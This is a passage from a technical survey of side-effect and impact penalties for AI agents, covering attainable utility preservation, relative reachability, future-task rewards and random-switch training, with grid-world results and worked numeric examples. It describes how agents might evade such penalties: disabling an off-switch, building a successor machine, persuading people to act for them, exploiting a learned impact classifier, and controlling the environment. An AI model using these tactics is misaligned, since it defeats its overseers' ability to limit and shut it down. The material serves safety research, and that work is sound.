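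r − λ × [sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)].

The denominator keeps the penalty on a similar scale in different worlds, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Turner and colleagues used 30 randomly chosen auxiliary functions, none of which described a side effect, and found that five were enough. They infer that goals have a lot in common, so preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary goals tends to preserve the ability to pursue the right one.

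The experiments used five worlds, each with one thing the agent should not do: push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or stop a pallet already on its way to someone.

| Agent | Failed on |
|---|---|
| Full method, with planning and rollouts | nothing |
| Same method, learned from experience without rollouts | off-switch |
| Same method, counting only lost ability | off-switch |
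| Same method, never-acted baseline | vase |
| Same method, starting-state baseline | off-switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | crate, person, off-switch |

An agent that has been switched off can't achieve anything, so disabling its off switch increases its abilities. A penalty that counts only losses of ability would not penalise this, which is why Turner and colleagues use the absolute change in ability. The sum of foreseeable losses also would not penalise an AI for gaining power over people until somebody's risk of disaster rose.

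Their calculations also show that the penalty for disabling an off switch can be much smaller without rollouts. Suppose the agent gets one point for every step it stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. A one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of 1, while a rollout that continues until the agent is switched off gives about 250.

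In these worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and with it every chance of auxiliary reward, which made the scaled penalty exactly 1. The agent's net reward for reaching the goal was therefore 1 − λ, so it never did so when λ was above 1. When λ was very low, it started pushing the crate into the corner. There was a usable range between these values, as in the first row of the table for c, but grid worlds contain no news reports or other sources of fixed penalties that might eliminate that range.

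Naiff and Goel describe how an agent can get around a penalty based on its own abilities by building a second machine and letting that machine gain power. The penalty covers only what the agent itself can do. The agent could also persuade a person to act for it. Armstrong's approach has an advantage here because it penalises effects on a list of facts about the world, whoever produces them. Relative reachability has a related problem, because a sufficiently powerful agent could do great damage while keeping the ability to reverse it.

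### Leaving future tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want another task done in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it later. They therefore reward the agent for staying able to do future tasks drawn at random.

On its own, this reward encourages interference. If a person is about to eat some food, the agent has a reason to take it away, because some future task might need it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent that did nothing during the first task. Both then attempt the same future task, and the reward comes only when both have finished. If Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps that task i takes from state s, the value of that task is

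Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))].

If the person would have eaten the food anyway, the reference agent can't do the task either, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the food. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without randomness, this reward never gives the agent a reason to depart from the baseline, and that it creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In their grid worlds, the version with a reference agent avoided both side effects and interference, while the version without one interfered. An older method that rewarded only the ability to return to the starting state failed when the task itself required an irreversible step.

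### Which of these penalties could an experiment check?

Without randomness, each plan leads to a single state, so pairing is not an issue. The three penalties have different requirements when the world is random.

The penalty in attainable utility preservation subtracts two values of Qᵢ, each an average over everything that might follow an action. Experimenters could estimate these averages by tossing a coin to choose between acting and doing nothing in many similar situations, then having the agent pursue function i. The agent would have to pursue it about as well as possible, but the experimenters would not need to assume anything about how the outcomes of acting pair up with the outcomes of doing nothing.

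Relative reachability as written compares two particular states, one with the agent and one without it, and in a random world both are random. Suppose the world has only two states, vase intact and vase broken, and wind breaks the vase half the time whatever the agent does. The agent can break an intact vase but cannot repair a broken one. The penalty is then 1/2 when the vase is broken with the agent and intact without it, and 0 otherwise.

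| Method | Expected penalty for a harmless agent |
|---|---|
| Same wind in both branches | 0 |
| Independent wind in each branch | 1/8 |
| Opposite outcomes in the two branches | 1/4 |
| Average the reachabilities first, then subtract | 0 |

The measures in the first three rows require a coupling that no trial can confirm. The measure in the last row needs only the separate distributions, so a random switch could identify it, but this measure lets gains and losses cancel.

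The future-task reward also depends on a pairing, since it uses the larger of two step counts from different branches. Krakovna and colleagues' general formula multiplies the probabilities of the two counts, which amounts to assuming that the runs are independent. This assumption can bring back the incentive to interfere. Suppose that a task takes one step in calm weather and three in wind, each half the time, and that γ = 0.9:

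| | Agent leaves the wind alone | Agent shelters its own route from the wind |
|---|---|---|
| Same weather in both runs | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| Independent weather | 0.772 | 0.814 |

If both runs have the same weather, the agent gains nothing from the shelter. If the weather in the two runs is independent, a harmless agent loses reward whenever it has worse weather than the reference agent, so it has a reason to control the weather. Krakovna and colleagues' proof covers only worlds without randomness, so this example doesn't contradict it.

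### Training an agent with a random switch

None of this work tests stochastic undo. The 2018 experiments used a perfect model of the world to determine what would happen if the AI did nothing, and Armstrong and Levinstein report no experiment. Naiff and Goel suggest that the penalty could instead come from a separate classifier trained on people's ratings of impact, but they warn that the AI may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

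Designers could instead train an agent on measured outcomes. They would run it many times, let a switch erase its output in some of the runs, and penalise it for the difference in outcomes between those runs and the rest. The penalty would apply to the whole batch, because no single run shows an effect.

The measured effect would also contain sampling error, and an agent could learn to reduce that error. Suppose that rivers vary with a standard deviation of five bad days, that each batch has 100 towns in each branch, and that the penalty is the size of the difference between the two means. An agent that does nothing will have an average penalty of about 0.56, by chance. An agent that holds every river in its own branch at exactly the normal average will have an average penalty of about 0.40, because only the undone towns still vary. The true average effect is zero for both agents, yet training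 would favour the one that took control of the rivers.

The designers could remove this advantage by splitting each batch at random into two halves, estimating the effect separately in each, and using the product of the two estimates as the penalty. The expected penalty is then the square of the true average effect, however much the rivers vary. The agent would neither gain nor lose by controlling the rivers. To discourage that control, the designers would have to penalise changes in the spread of outcomes as well as in their mean.
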